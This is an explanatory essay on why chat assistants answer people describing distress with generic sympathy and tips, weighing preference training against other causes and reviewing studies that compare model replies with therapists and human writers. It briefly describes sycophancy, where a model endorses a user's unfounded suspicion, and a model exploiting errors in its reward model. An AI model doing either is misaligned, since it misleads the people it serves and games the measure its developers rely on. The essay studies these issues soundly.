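# Why chat assistants give generic advice to users describing distress, and how preference training contributes

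## The situation and how assistants are trained

A chat assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers typed messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical model that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. People use assistants to look things up, write and program, and some also tell the assistant that they feel bad or are doing badly. Such a message is a distress disclosure, whether or not the user asks for advice. Assistants often respond with a little sympathy and then a few suggestions that would suit almost anyone, such as resting, exercising, breaking tasks into smaller ones or talking to somebody.

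Chat assistants may give generic advice to distressed users partly because of preference training, in which a company adjusts its model toward replies that people, or other models, have judged better. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because several other things could produce the same habit. Distress here means ordinary problems (fatigue, burnout, failing at work or study). Crises such as suicidal intent raise mostly different problems.

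### One message, three causes

A user might write, "I've been exhausted for weeks and my work is getting worse." A typical reply would be something like, "I'm sorry, that sounds really draining, and it makes sense that your work is suffering. Try to protect your sleep, take short breaks, get some exercise, and split big tasks into smaller ones. It can also help to talk to someone you trust, or to a doctor if this goes on."

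Nothing in that reply is wrong. Whether it is any use depends on why the user is exhausted, and the message gives no clue.

Suppose the user has a newborn at home. They know why they are tired, and they would like to follow the advice to "protect your sleep" but can't. A useful answer would discuss who gets up at night, whether a relative could take one of the nights, and how to get lighter duties at work for a few months, since the worst of it will probably pass.

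Untreated sleep apnoea needs a different response. Breathing stops repeatedly during the night, so a person can spend eight hours in bed and still wake up worn out, often without knowing why. Going to bed earlier does little. The user needs a sleep test and then treatment, and the assistant can start by asking whether they snore or whether anyone has noticed them stop breathing. The typical reply mentions a doctor last, and only "if this goes on", even though the problem has already gone on for weeks.

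Or perhaps a colleague left in the spring and the user has been doing two jobs ever since. Splitting up the tasks doesn't reduce the work, and exercise takes an hour out of a day that was already too short. The solution has to come from whoever assigns the work, so this user could use help deciding what to drop and proposing that to a manager.

The typical reply is generic, meaning that it would suit, almost unchanged, many users whose problems have different causes. A tailored reply depends on the user's circumstances and on the kind of help they want. The exhausted user has not asked for anything and may want only to be heard. An assistant that has only the one sentence to go on cannot know which of the three answers to write unless it asks or already knows more about the user.

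### How many people write such messages

In February 2026, one in ten US adults reported using chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. That figure includes adults who never use chatbots. The preprint *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* covers only people who use general-purpose generative AI. Of its 584 respondents, 29.3% had turned to AI for emotional support or coping advice, and the share was 47.0% among those in severe distress. These figures all depend on what people recall and are willing to report, but the higher rate among severely distressed respondents suggests that users who bring their troubles to an assistant are disproportionately those with serious troubles.

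Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to analyze roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, one per user. About 6% were requests for personal guidance. Of those, 27% concerned health and wellness and 26% concerned careers, so each topic accounted for about one conversation in sixty. The study counted only conversations in which people ask what they should do, so it may well have excluded bare complaints like the exhausted user's. The true number of distress disclosures may therefore be higher, but it can't be determined from these data.

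### From predicting text to answering people

Developers start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At this stage the model can continue a document but does not reliably respond to a user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, receives an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Given the exhausted user's message, a model like this might continue the complaint or write the next few posts of a forum thread.

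Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers collect messages paired with example replies and train the model to imitate the replies, still one token at a time. The model picks up the question-and-answer format and whatever else the examples have in common. If the people who wrote the replies responded to tiredness with sympathy and tips, the model will tend to do the same, even before raters have compared any replies.

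Preference training usually follows. A rater, either a person or a model, compares two or more replies to the same message and picks the best one. These choices make up the preference data. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning pushes the model toward particular words, while preference training works on whole replies and also shows the model what to avoid.

Lambert regards this stage as largely a matter of style, and he illustrates it with a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. In the blunt reply, the assistant tells the user that they'll be fine and that they should run through the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. In the warm reply, it calls the situation stressful and the reaction normal, then suggests one practice run, one or two main points, and rest. Lambert invented the pair to show a difference in tone, and the warm reply is nicer to receive,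 but the advice is much the same in both. Neither reply contains a question about what the user is afraid of, and either would suit nearly anyone with a presentation the next day. Training a model to give the second reply instead of the first makes its answers kinder but leaves them about as generic.

Many current models go through a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers. This works for mathematics and code, but no program can check whether a reply helped an exhausted person. For messages like this one, developers have to rely on someone's judgement of which reply is better.

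### The mathematics of a preference

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters rank candidate replies. When several raters have judged the same replies, developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority. They use the result to train a reward model, which can score any reply. Then they use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring replies.

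The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons. Write x for the user's message, y₁ and y₂ for two replies, and r(x, y) for the score of a reply. Then

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to every reply's score doesn't change it.

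To train the reward model, developers feed it the recorded comparisons and adjust it to minimise the average of

−log σ(r(x, preferred reply) − r(x, rejected reply)).

This quantity is large when the reward model scores the rejected reply higher, and shrinks as the preferred reply's score rises above the rejected one's. Suppose raters compare the stock reply to the exhausted user with a particular alternative, and choose the stock reply 55 times in 100. The scores that best fit those choices put the stock reply about 0.2 higher. So even a slight and inconsistent preference produces a difference in the scores.

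Next, developers train the language model itself. Call it π, so that π(y | x) is the probability that it gives reply y to message x. The reference model, π_ref, is the same model as it stood before preference training. Developers look for the π that maximises

expected reward − β × divergence of π from π_ref.

The expected reward is the average score of the replies that π produces. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same replies. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as π favours replies that the reference model would rarely produce. The positive number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and Lambert warns that a model optimised too hard against such an approximation will start to exploit its errors.

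Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same target with less machinery. The objective above has a known solution, in which each reply's reference probability is multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one. Turn that relation around and the score can be written in terms of the language model:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x.

Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and the last term cancels, since both replies answer the same message. What remains is

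P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(β log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))).

With direct preference optimization (DPO), developers can now adjust the model π directly until it fits the raters' recorded choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still uses the same kind of judgements as RLHF, so Coyne treats almost everything he says about raters in RLHF as true of DPO too. An argument based on what raters like applies to both methods.

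### Who the raters are

Many raters are paid workers. A developer contracts with a data vendor, the two agree on detailed written instructions, and the vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches. Lambert describes a small contract as costing around half a million dollars. In an early interface from Anthropic, a worker talked with the model and then marked a preference between two replies on an eight-point scale. The developers reduced that mark to a win or loss before training the reward model, so a slight preference for a stock reply counted the same as a strong one.

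Ordinary users also rate replies. Some applications show two replies side by side and let the user pick, and many put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. In some applications the company trains on these ratings, and in others it only uses them to compare models. Users have an advantage over the paid workers because they know their own circumstances, such as whether there is a baby in the house.

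The third kind of rater is another model. In Anthropic's recent work on excessive agreement in relationship advice, researchers wrote artificial scenarios and had Claude produce two responses to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well each response fitted Anthropic's written principles for the model's behaviour. The proportions of human and model data behind current assistants are not public. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released its full human preference data along with its collection methods. Outsiders studying how raters treat distress disclosures have to rely on public datasets and their own experiments.

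It also matters what a rater thinks the question is. Coyne separates three roles. A rater may apply the designers' policy to cases the designers had no time for, supply evidence about some fact, or act as one member of a representative group with the standing to decide how the system should behave. For the exhausted user, "Which reply fits our guidelines?" and "Which reply would help this person more?" could have different answers. The second question is very hard for a rater who knows nothing about the person, while "Which do you prefer?" is easy to answer.

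Whatever the question, raters can only pick the better of the replies they are shown. Developers also try to collect comparisons of replies from the model they are training or a closely related one, because such data work better, according to Lambert. If that model already responds to users who say they are tired with sympathy and tips, a rater will often be choosing between two replies of that kind. The data then show which one reads better, but not how a tailored reply would have fared.

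### The argument

The claim that preference training helps to produce generic replies depends on four premises.

1. Raters who compare replies to a distress disclosure tend to like generic replies, and prefer them to the tailored replies or questions that a model might have offered instead.
2. Preference data record that liking, and reward models trained on the data extend it to messages that no rater has seen. (Under DPO the language model takes over the reward model's part.)
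3. Optimisation strengthens the liking, so that a modest lead in the raters' choices becomes a much larger lead in what the assistant writes.
4. Other causes, among them the text used in pretraining, the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, safety rules and a company's own decisions about tone, do not account for the whole effect.

If all four premises are true, preference training makes assistants give generic replies to people like the exhausted user more often than they otherwise would. The fourth premise is needed because the first three could be true of a model that had already learned the stock reply from its examples, in which case preference training would have changed very little.

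## What makes a reply generic, and how common such replies are

Checking these premises requires telling generic replies from tailored ones, which can mostly be done with a substitution test. The test is to change the cause of the user's distress and see whether the same reply still fits. A reply that fits many different causes is generic.

The stock reply fits the new parent, the user with sleep apnoea and the overworked employee about equally well. The advice "Send your manager a list of both jobs and ask which duties can wait" is tailored, because it helps the overworked employee and makes no sense for the other two. Many replies mix stock and tailored advice. If an assistant gives four stock suggestions and adds a fifth about the departed colleague's duties, the reply is mostly generic, but the fifth suggestion is probably the one the user needed.

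The stock advice about sleep and exercise would be harder to excuse if the exhausted user had already given the cause, for example by writing, "I've been doing two jobs since my colleague left in the spring." The test still works in that case if we imagine that the user had named a different cause and consider how much of the reply would have to change.

### Faults that are easy to confuse with it

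How specific a reply is doesn't determine whether it is correct. A generic reply may be entirely correct, while an assistant that tells the user with sleep apnoea that they are short of iron and should take a supplement every morning has named a specific cause and got it wrong.

Whether a reply is cold is also separate from whether it is generic. Lambert's warm reply to the nervous presenter was about as generic as his blunt one, while "You're doing two people's work, so tell your manager which half is going to stop" is brusque but tailored.

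Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. For example, an assistant might agree with a user that their manager doubled their workload to force them out, when the only basis for this is the user's suspicion. That reply would be sycophantic but not generic, because it is about a particular manager and workload and would make no sense to the parent of a newborn.

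Length is also a poor guide to whether a reply is generic. The three-word question "Do you snore?" checks for one possible cause, while an assistant can write several hundred words about stress that don't depend on anything in the user's life.

### Hard cases

Paraphrasing the user's message can make a generic reply look tailored. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) includes a reply that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote to someone who kept flying into a rage over a video game. The reply mentions the game and the frustration, then suggests time limits, breathing exercises or meditation, physical activity, positive self-talk, talking to someone, and perhaps a therapist. Nearly all of it would still fit if the user had been revising for an exam instead of gaming. The test should therefore be applied only after removing whatever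 the reply repeats from the user's message.

Some paraphrases are still specific to the user. Gueorguieva and colleagues also count it as paraphrasing when a writer interprets what the other person feels. "It sounds as though you're afraid of what happens if you say no" goes well beyond what the exhausted user wrote, and it would be false of many other exhausted people. It is a guess about this user, who can correct it.

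Advice can be generic and still be worth including. "See a doctor if you've been exhausted for weeks" is generic because it suits almost any cause of exhaustion, but it is good advice, and for a user with sleep apnoea it is the most important sentence in the reply. Problems arise when such advice replaces something more useful, or when the assistant makes it hard to find among four weaker suggestions.

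It makes more sense to apply the test to the comfort and advice in a reply, and to count questions separately. "What changed around the time this started?" is strictly generic, because it would suit almost anybody, but users will answer it differently, and the next reply can depend on what they say.

### One template, six models

Gueorguieva and colleagues measured how similar models' replies to distress are in form. They collected 3,265 replies from six models and 1,290 from people, all to Reddit posts, and labelled the phrases in each reply using a set of ten "tactics". The letters in brackets are the codes used in the template below.

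| Tactic | How it might sound to the exhausted user |
|---|---|
| Emotional expression (X) | "I'm so sorry." |
| Validation (V) | "Anyone would find that hard." |
| Paraphrasing (P) | "You've been worn out for weeks." |
| Empowerment (E) | "You're stronger than you think." |
| Reappraisal (R) | "This won't last for ever." |
| Advice (A) | "Try going to bed earlier." |
| Information (I) | "Poor sleep affects concentration." |
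| Self-disclosure | "I went through this last year." |
| Assistance | "I'm here if you want to talk." |
| Questioning | "When did it start?" |

In Study 1, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 each answered 101 posts about relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel and mental health. The researchers also paid 27 writers with degrees in psychology or a related field to write a total of 290 replies, responding as a close friend would. Three people labelled the same 100 replies and agreed reasonably well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One of them then labelled the rest.

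Study 2 was a larger test with newer models from the same families. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered 1,000 posts from seven forums, though a content filter stopped GPT-4o from answering 38 of them. For the human replies, the researchers took the most upvoted comment of at least 100 words under each post. There were too many replies to label by hand, so another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labeled them.

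Once each tactic is a letter, a reply becomes a short string, and the researchers could search the strings for patterns. Most of the models' replies opened like this:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

Square brackets mean any of the letters inside, a plus sign means one or more in a row, and a question mark means the item is optional. So the model may begin by expressing an emotion. It then paraphrases and validates in any order, may express emotion again or offer encouragement, and moves on to advice, information and further paraphrasing. The full template allows up to two more rounds, each with validation, emotion, encouragement or reappraisal, followed by more advice and information.

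The stock reply to the exhausted user is coded X V P A, and the whole reply fits the opening pattern. "I'm sorry" expresses an emotion (X), "it makes sense that" validates (V), and "your work is suffering" paraphrases (P). Everything after that is advice (A), which counts once because the researchers merged repeats of the same tactic.

A reply could match the template and then continue beyond it, so the researchers also measured how much of each matching reply the template covered.

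| Writer | Replies | Replies that match the full template | Average share of a matching reply covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 101 | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 101 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 101 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Paid human writers | 290 | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 962 | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,000 | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1,000 | 59.9% | 81.1% |
| Reddit commenters | 1,000 | 6.4% | 90.3% |

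The researchers built the template from the Study 1 replies, so it was bound to fit those well. The held-out range of 60–83% is the fairer measure because it comes from models and posts that weren't used to build the template. That range is still high for a pattern shared by three companies' models across subjects as different as a breakup and a bad job.

The models in Study 1 rarely asked questions. GPT-4 Turbo did so in 6 of its 101 replies, Llama 3.1 in 11 and Qwen2.5 in 1, and the paid writers asked them more often. A question is a grounding act, meaning that it checks or builds shared understanding. Of the ten tactics, asking a question is the one that could let an assistant find out whether the exhausted user has a baby or a breathing problem. Readers still rated the models' replies as more empathic than the human ones.

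### How much the match rates prove

A reply can follow the template and still be tailored. For example, this reply is also X V P A: "I'm sorry, that's a lot to carry. You've been doing your colleague's job since the spring. Send your manager a list of both jobs and ask which duties can wait." The labels record that a reply contains advice, but not whether the advice depends on the user's problem.

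A reply can match the template without giving advice, because paraphrasing can fill the same slot. In Study 2, 82.9% of Llama 3.3's replies matched the template but only 54.6% contained any advice, so at least 28% of all its replies matched without it. Some of those may have been little more than sympathy and a summary of the post.

The paid writers, who were educated people comforting a stranger in writing, also gave advice in 88.6% of their replies and paraphrased in 91.0%, close to the models' rates of 89–99% and 97–100%. They varied the order more than the models did and used a wider range of tactics. A few may have had help from a chatbot. The researchers removed the obvious cases but could not rule out others, and any that remain would have raised the human match rate.

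Part of the large gap between the models and the Reddit commenters comes from how the template works. It has no place for a personal story, and 68.2% of the comments contained one. A comment that opens with "I burned out two years ago" doesn't match, whatever advice follows. Models have no such experiences to describe, and in Study 1 they told no personal stories. The commenters' 6.4% therefore partly reflects that people describe their own experiences, and it is weak evidence that their advice was better fitted to the person asking.

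Advice was also less common in replies from the newer models. It fell from 96.0% of replies in GPT-4 Turbo to 55.2% in GPT-4o, from 89.1% to 54.6% between the two Llama versions, and from 99.0% to 81.0% between the two Qwen versions. Developers may have changed the models' behaviour, but the posts and the labelling method changed too, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the fall is due to the models. Study 2 drew on forums such as r/offmychest, where many people may want to be heard more than advised. It also used Claude to label replies, whereas Study 1 used people. When the researchers ran Claude on the Study 1 replies, its labels for advice overlapped well with the human ones (an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect), though it was much less reliable on validation (0.59) and information (0.62). The fall in advice is large enough that labelling error probably doesn't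 explain all of it.

The instructions probably made the models' replies more alike than they would be in ordinary use. In Study 1, each model got the same short prompt to act as a peer supporter and write 100 to 150 words. The models in Study 2 also had a 150-word limit. Replies sometimes ran over, and GPT-4 Turbo's averaged 234 words. But GPT-4o's replies varied little in length, averaging 179 words with a standard deviation of 8, compared with 99 for the Reddit comments, whose writers had no target length. Every reply was also a single message to a stranger who would never write back, so there was little reason to ask questions. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe their results as a baseline because they could not study assistants that remember earlier conversations or have a persona.

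They also argue that a model that answers every kind of trouble in the same way must be ignoring some features of the situation, and that this may be one reason models validate users who are mistaken. But they reject the comparison with an automated voicemail message, because the replies refer back to what the person wrote. Both points seem fair. Models' replies to distress have a very regular form, and a writer who always moves from sympathy to suggestions without asking anything will often produce generic suggestions. How often this happens is still an open question, because match rates cannot distinguish a generic reply from a tailored one with the same outline.

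### Advice and questions, compared with therapists

Therapists are a useful comparison because part of their job is finding out about the client. But their aims differ from a chat assistant's, which affects how to interpret the two studies that count what therapists and assistants do.

Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 (70B and 13B). These models are now outdated, but the study is an early measurement of generic replies. The researchers told each model to act as a therapist practising motivational interviewing, which helps clients find their own reasons to change. The models wrote single replies within transcripts of real sessions and held whole conversations with simulated clients. A classifier built on GPT then sorted what the models and human therapists said into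 13 kinds of behaviour. To learn what good and bad therapy look like, they ran the same classifier on 259 real sessions that experts had marked as high or low quality.

All four models offered solutions more often than the average human therapist: GPT-4 by 31.9 percentage points, GPT-3.5 by 23.1, the larger Llama 2 by 19.9 and the smaller one by 8.5. Therapists in low-quality sessions offered solutions more often than those in high-quality sessions, but less often than any of the models. GPT-4 also asked about clients' experiences less often than the average therapist, by 14.2 points, and about their emotions less often, by 9.5 points. When clients shared negative emotions, the closest match in these data to users describing distress, GPT-4 offered solutions more often than the average therapist by 18.1 points.

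All four models reflected back what they had heard about clients' needs and strengths more often than both average and good therapists. This sounds a lot like the first half of the template. The classifier was fairly crude, scoring 57.7% on macro-F1 (an average over the 13 categories) compared with 14.1% for random guessing, so the larger differences are more reliable than the smaller ones.

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) tested seven chatbots as ordinary users would find them. They gave the chatbots and 17 licensed therapists the same two scripted conversations, each with five or six messages from the user. In one, the user is caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents. In the other, the user describes depression and social anxiety and later mentions suicidal thoughts. The chatbots,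 all May 2024 versions, were three general assistants (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet), two companion apps (Replika and Pi) and two apps on which people build their own characters (Character.ai and Chai). Two researchers coded the replies with a standard list of therapeutic interventions, and the averages cover both conversations.

| Code | Therapists | Chatbots | U | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
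| Asks the user to elaborate | 6.6 | 3.4 | 9 | .001 |
| Suggests something | 3.0 | 7.4 | 12.5 | .003 |
| Reassures | 0.2 | 1.6 | 23 | .02 |
| Teaches about psychology | 2.4 | 3.7 | 22.5 | .02 |
| Affirms | 0.8 | 2.3 | 28 | .045 |
| Sympathises | 2.1 | 3.3 | 37.5 | .16 |
| Self-discloses | 2.7 | 2.0 | 45.5 | .37 |
| Names the user's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 | 55 | .78 |

The U column gives the Mann–Whitney statistic, which compares every therapist with every chatbot, making 17 × 7 = 119 pairs. If the two groups behaved alike, each would score higher in about half the pairs and U would be close to 59.5. For elaboration, U is 9, meaning that a chatbot asked for more detail than a therapist in only about 9 of the 119 pairs, with ties counted as half. Because the researchers ran eight of these tests, some P values could be low by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold of .05 by the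 number of tests, which gives about .006. Only elaboration and suggestions have P values below that, and these are the two codes most directly relevant to generic advice.

The chatbots also wrote more, averaging about 1,415 words to the therapists' 393. Longer replies have more room for both suggestions and questions, so length may partly explain the difference in advice. Yet the chatbots asked for detail only about half as often as the therapists. The shortage of questions is therefore the more solid finding, and it agrees with what the other researchers saw in different models under different instructions.

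Most of the 17 therapists thought of therapy as inquiry and tried to avoid giving advice. A user who asks a chat assistant what to do may reasonably want those seven suggestions. The script also moved on to the next message regardless of the reply, so nobody's questions got a real answer. These counts show that chatbots advise more and ask less than therapists do, but they don't measure how many of the suggestions were generic.

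### Advice that therapists found generic

Scholich and colleagues had therapists comment aloud on replies from ChatGPT, Pi and Replika without telling them which chatbot wrote which reply. The therapists liked much of what they read, especially the validation and how the chatbots reflected feelings back, but they liked the advice less. One therapist found ChatGPT's suggestion to engage in relaxing activities dismissive and said, "It's just so generic."

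Another therapist came close to applying the substitution test to Replika's reply, which had encouraged the user to reason with the family about the girlfriend. The therapist pointed out that in some traditional households the father's word is final, so the advice would be useless there and might put the user off altogether. A third therapist, reading Pi's reply, remarked that nobody knew whether the user had met the girlfriend last week or three years ago. Both chatbots gave advice that depended on such facts without trying to learn them.

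Psychologists and counsellors working with researchers at Brown University reported much the same. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues followed seven trained peer counsellors from May 2023 to October 2024 as they tried to make language models act as counsellors. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku. The peer counsellors wrote prompts based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which a therapist helps a client examine unhelpful thoughts, and tested the prompts on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 further sessions, which the researchers had simulated from public transcripts of human counselling.

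The resulting list of 15 ethical problems begins with what the researchers describe as a one-size-fits-all intervention. In several sessions, the model kept classifying quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", a CBT term for seeing things as all good or all bad. One psychologist complained of "oversimplified and irrelevant template advice" that could have come from a self-help book. A peer counsellor noticed that the model consistently offered advice even when nobody needed any.

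In one of the simulated sessions, a client from the Global South says that they broke some rules, that their mother found out, and that seeing her hurt makes them sad. The model replies that the client's worth does not depend on someone else's actions or words, even those of someone they loved and trusted. That reply would better suit a person whose partner had just insulted them than this client, who is sad about having hurt someone else. The client had already explained the cause of their sadness, so the poor fit was not due to missing information.

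Examples like this show that several models give generic advice and that trained people recognise it, but not how common it is. The psychologists were looking for ethical violations, so they naturally paid attention to faults, and Iftikhar and colleagues did not count how many of the 137 sessions contained generic advice. Some of the rigidity could also come from prompts that told the models to deliver CBT, and that part would not show up when a user simply tells an assistant that they are tired.

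### Whether instructions change the habit

At least some models can give less generic replies when told to, so it makes sense to ask which stage of training taught them to give generic advice. When Chiu and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask more about the client's experiences, such questions rose from 29.9% to 57.0%. When they told it to do less problem-solving, problem-solving fell from 47.6% to 26.5%. The other models followed the instructions only in part. GPT-3.5 asked more questions but went on solving problems almost as often as before, and the two Llama 2 models offered fewer solutions without asking more questions.

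The peer counsellors in the Brown study, by contrast, revised their prompts for 18 months and still found the advice generic. The two results are compatible. Chiu and colleagues measured how often a model asked or advised, not how skilfully, and a one-sentence instruction may change frequency more easily than it changes how well the advice fits the person. Newer models may respond better on both counts. The most recent models whose replies these studies examined are GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, all older than the leading assistants of October 2026, so the percentages should not be assumed to apply to those assistants.

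By default, GPT-4 offered solutions and asked few questions, but for this model, at least, a prompt could change that. Chiu and colleagues suspected that RLHF caused the default, since it rewards models for helping users with tasks, based mainly on how helpful the next reply is. This was only a suggestion, because all four of their models had gone through RLHF and the researchers had no version without it for comparison.

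## Whether people are helped by the replies they rate highly

RLHF can only have taught models to give generic advice if raters like generic advice. Researchers have collected plenty of evidence about which replies people like when someone describes distress. But they measure approval in several ways, and a reply that does well on one measure may do badly on another.

Suppose the overworked employee gets the stock reply. They might judge it empathic, meaning that it reads as understanding and caring. They might also feel heard, which describes their own state rather than the text. They might follow the advice and start running before work. A month later they might be better off, or they might still be doing two jobs, now with less sleep. Someone who compares replies can report on the empathy and perhaps on feeling heard, but they choose a reply before anyone knows whether the advice will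 be followed or will help.

### Rated empathy and feeling heard

In *AI-Generated Empathy*, Ong and colleagues (2026) review recent experiments and conclude that people usually rate replies written by AI as more empathic than replies written by other people. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite the team's pooled estimate, from 19 effect sizes, as a Hedges' g of 0.54 (the difference between the two average ratings divided by their standard deviation). If the ratings follow a bell curve, this means that a randomly chosen rating of an AI reply is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human one about 65% of the time.

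The ratings that Gueorguieva and colleagues collected themselves are more relevant to generic replies, because most of the models' replies in that study followed the template. The three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for the paid human writers. The readers evidently didn't mind the template. Someone who reads only one such reply can't tell that the next user will get much the same one.

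*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), a systematic review, found that at least one chatbot came across as significantly more empathic than healthcare professionals in 13 of 15 comparisons. Both exceptions were in dermatology.

People's beliefs about who wrote a reply also affect their ratings. In CNA's *AI can be more comforting than a person*, psychologists Sarah Walker and Belén López-Pérez cite nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which the same AI replies seemed more empathic and supportive when researchers described them as human. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found no such penalty for advice labelled as AI. This disagreement matters little for preference training, because raters typically compare two replies from a model, and a penalty for being AI would lower both scores without changing which reply they choose.

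In Penn State's *Why do people prefer human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher?* (2026), the psychologist Joshua Wenger explains that AI replies made people feel more heard, cared for and validated than human replies did. Given a choice, people still preferred empathy from a human, even when it was of lower quality. So a high rating for a reply doesn't mean that the person wanted that kind of support.

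Long lists of advice may also make people feel less heard. Walker and López-Pérez mention a 2024 study in which excessive suggestions had this effect. They recommend asking whether the person wants advice, then offering one manageable step. The stock reply to the exhausted user makes about half a dozen suggestions without asking whether the user wants any.

### Why concrete suggestions comfort people

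Walker and López-Pérez are part of a team at the universities of Manchester and Durham that studied why AI messages comfort people. The team's paper in the journal *Emotion* covers five studies with 1,233 participants, according to the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026). People, ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the messages, which responded to everyday situations such as being passed over for a promotion.

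In one experiment, 390 participants imagined a situation involving anger, sadness or fear, then read a message without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They found the AI messages more supportive than the human ones for anger and fear, but not reliably different for sadness. In the fear scenario, AI messages made people calmer than human messages did, but didn't reduce their fear any more. A user who is worn out and doing badly at work is probably closest to the sadness scenario, so the AI messages' overall advantage may not apply to them.

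The preprint *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On* then tests two explanations for why AI messages improved people's emotions more than human messages did. In a study of 196 people, validation did not explain the difference. A study of 188 people identified "actionable support", meaning specific and realistic suggestions, as a key factor. Messages with such suggestions comforted people more whether a human or an AI wrote them, and human messages that offered comparable help did as well as the AI ones.

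The successful suggestions were "specific", but they could still have been generic, because a suggestion can say exactly what to do without being tailored to the person. The university's examples of actionable support include breathing techniques and step-by-step ways to reframe a thought. "Breathe in for four seconds and out for six, and keep going for five minutes" is precise and actionable, but it is still generic, because it would suit the new parent, the user with sleep apnoea and the overworked employee equally well.

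The experiments therefore give the premise some support. They suggest that raters will prefer a reply with concrete advice to one that only sympathises, even if the advice would suit almost anybody. They also suggest that raters may not reward the vaguest stock advice. López-Pérez contrasts people's habit of suggesting a walk or a cup of tea with the chatbot's more detailed instructions, and "get some exercise" seems closer to what people suggest.

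These experiments could not show whether tailored advice would have done even better. Participants imagined a situation described in a few sentences, which everyone in the experiment had read. The problem therefore had no hidden cause, such as a newborn, an undiagnosed illness or a vindictive manager, that generic advice could miss.

### Raters who are not the person in distress

Much of the other evidence comes from people judging replies to somebody else's trouble. In *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025), 830 US adults judged responses to 18 short scenes from couple therapy. Thirteen experts, most of them clinical psychologists, wrote the human responses. Their colleagues voted for the best one for each scene, and the researchers chose the best of ChatGPT's responses in a similar way. Participants generally rated ChatGPT higher on features of good therapy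 such as empathy and cultural competence, and could rarely tell which responses it had written. Only 18% of them had ever been in couple therapy. None was the client in the scene, so they could judge whether a response sounded like good therapy but had no way to find out whether it would have helped.

In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026) took 36 questions that young people had sent to ung.no, a Norwegian government advice service, and paired the professional's published answer to each with one from GPT-4. In a blind test, 123 school pupils aged 16 to 20 and 31 professionals from the service each rated the answers to two questions. The pupils rated ChatGPT's answers higher for relevance and utility, and their comments praised its clear, actionable advice. The professionals had no strong preference, but they were more critical of ChatGPT and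 often found its answers too detailed or lacking in empathy.

The professionals may have noticed faults that the pupils missed, but they may also have favoured the style of their own service, and 60% of them had never used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. The choice of questions is a more serious problem here, because the researchers removed any that contained highly specific information, such as where the young person lived or what their parents did for a living. This was sensible for privacy, but it excluded details that a tailored answer would use, so the remaining questions were probably the ones that generic answers suit best.

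*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with two popular human comments on each of 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. The raters were teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and others who give advice at work, and they were not told which replies came from a model. They ranked the models' replies higher overall and thought them warmer and more likely to be effective. But the posts described people's situations in some detail, which the models could have used, so the raters may have been favouring replies that were partly tailored.

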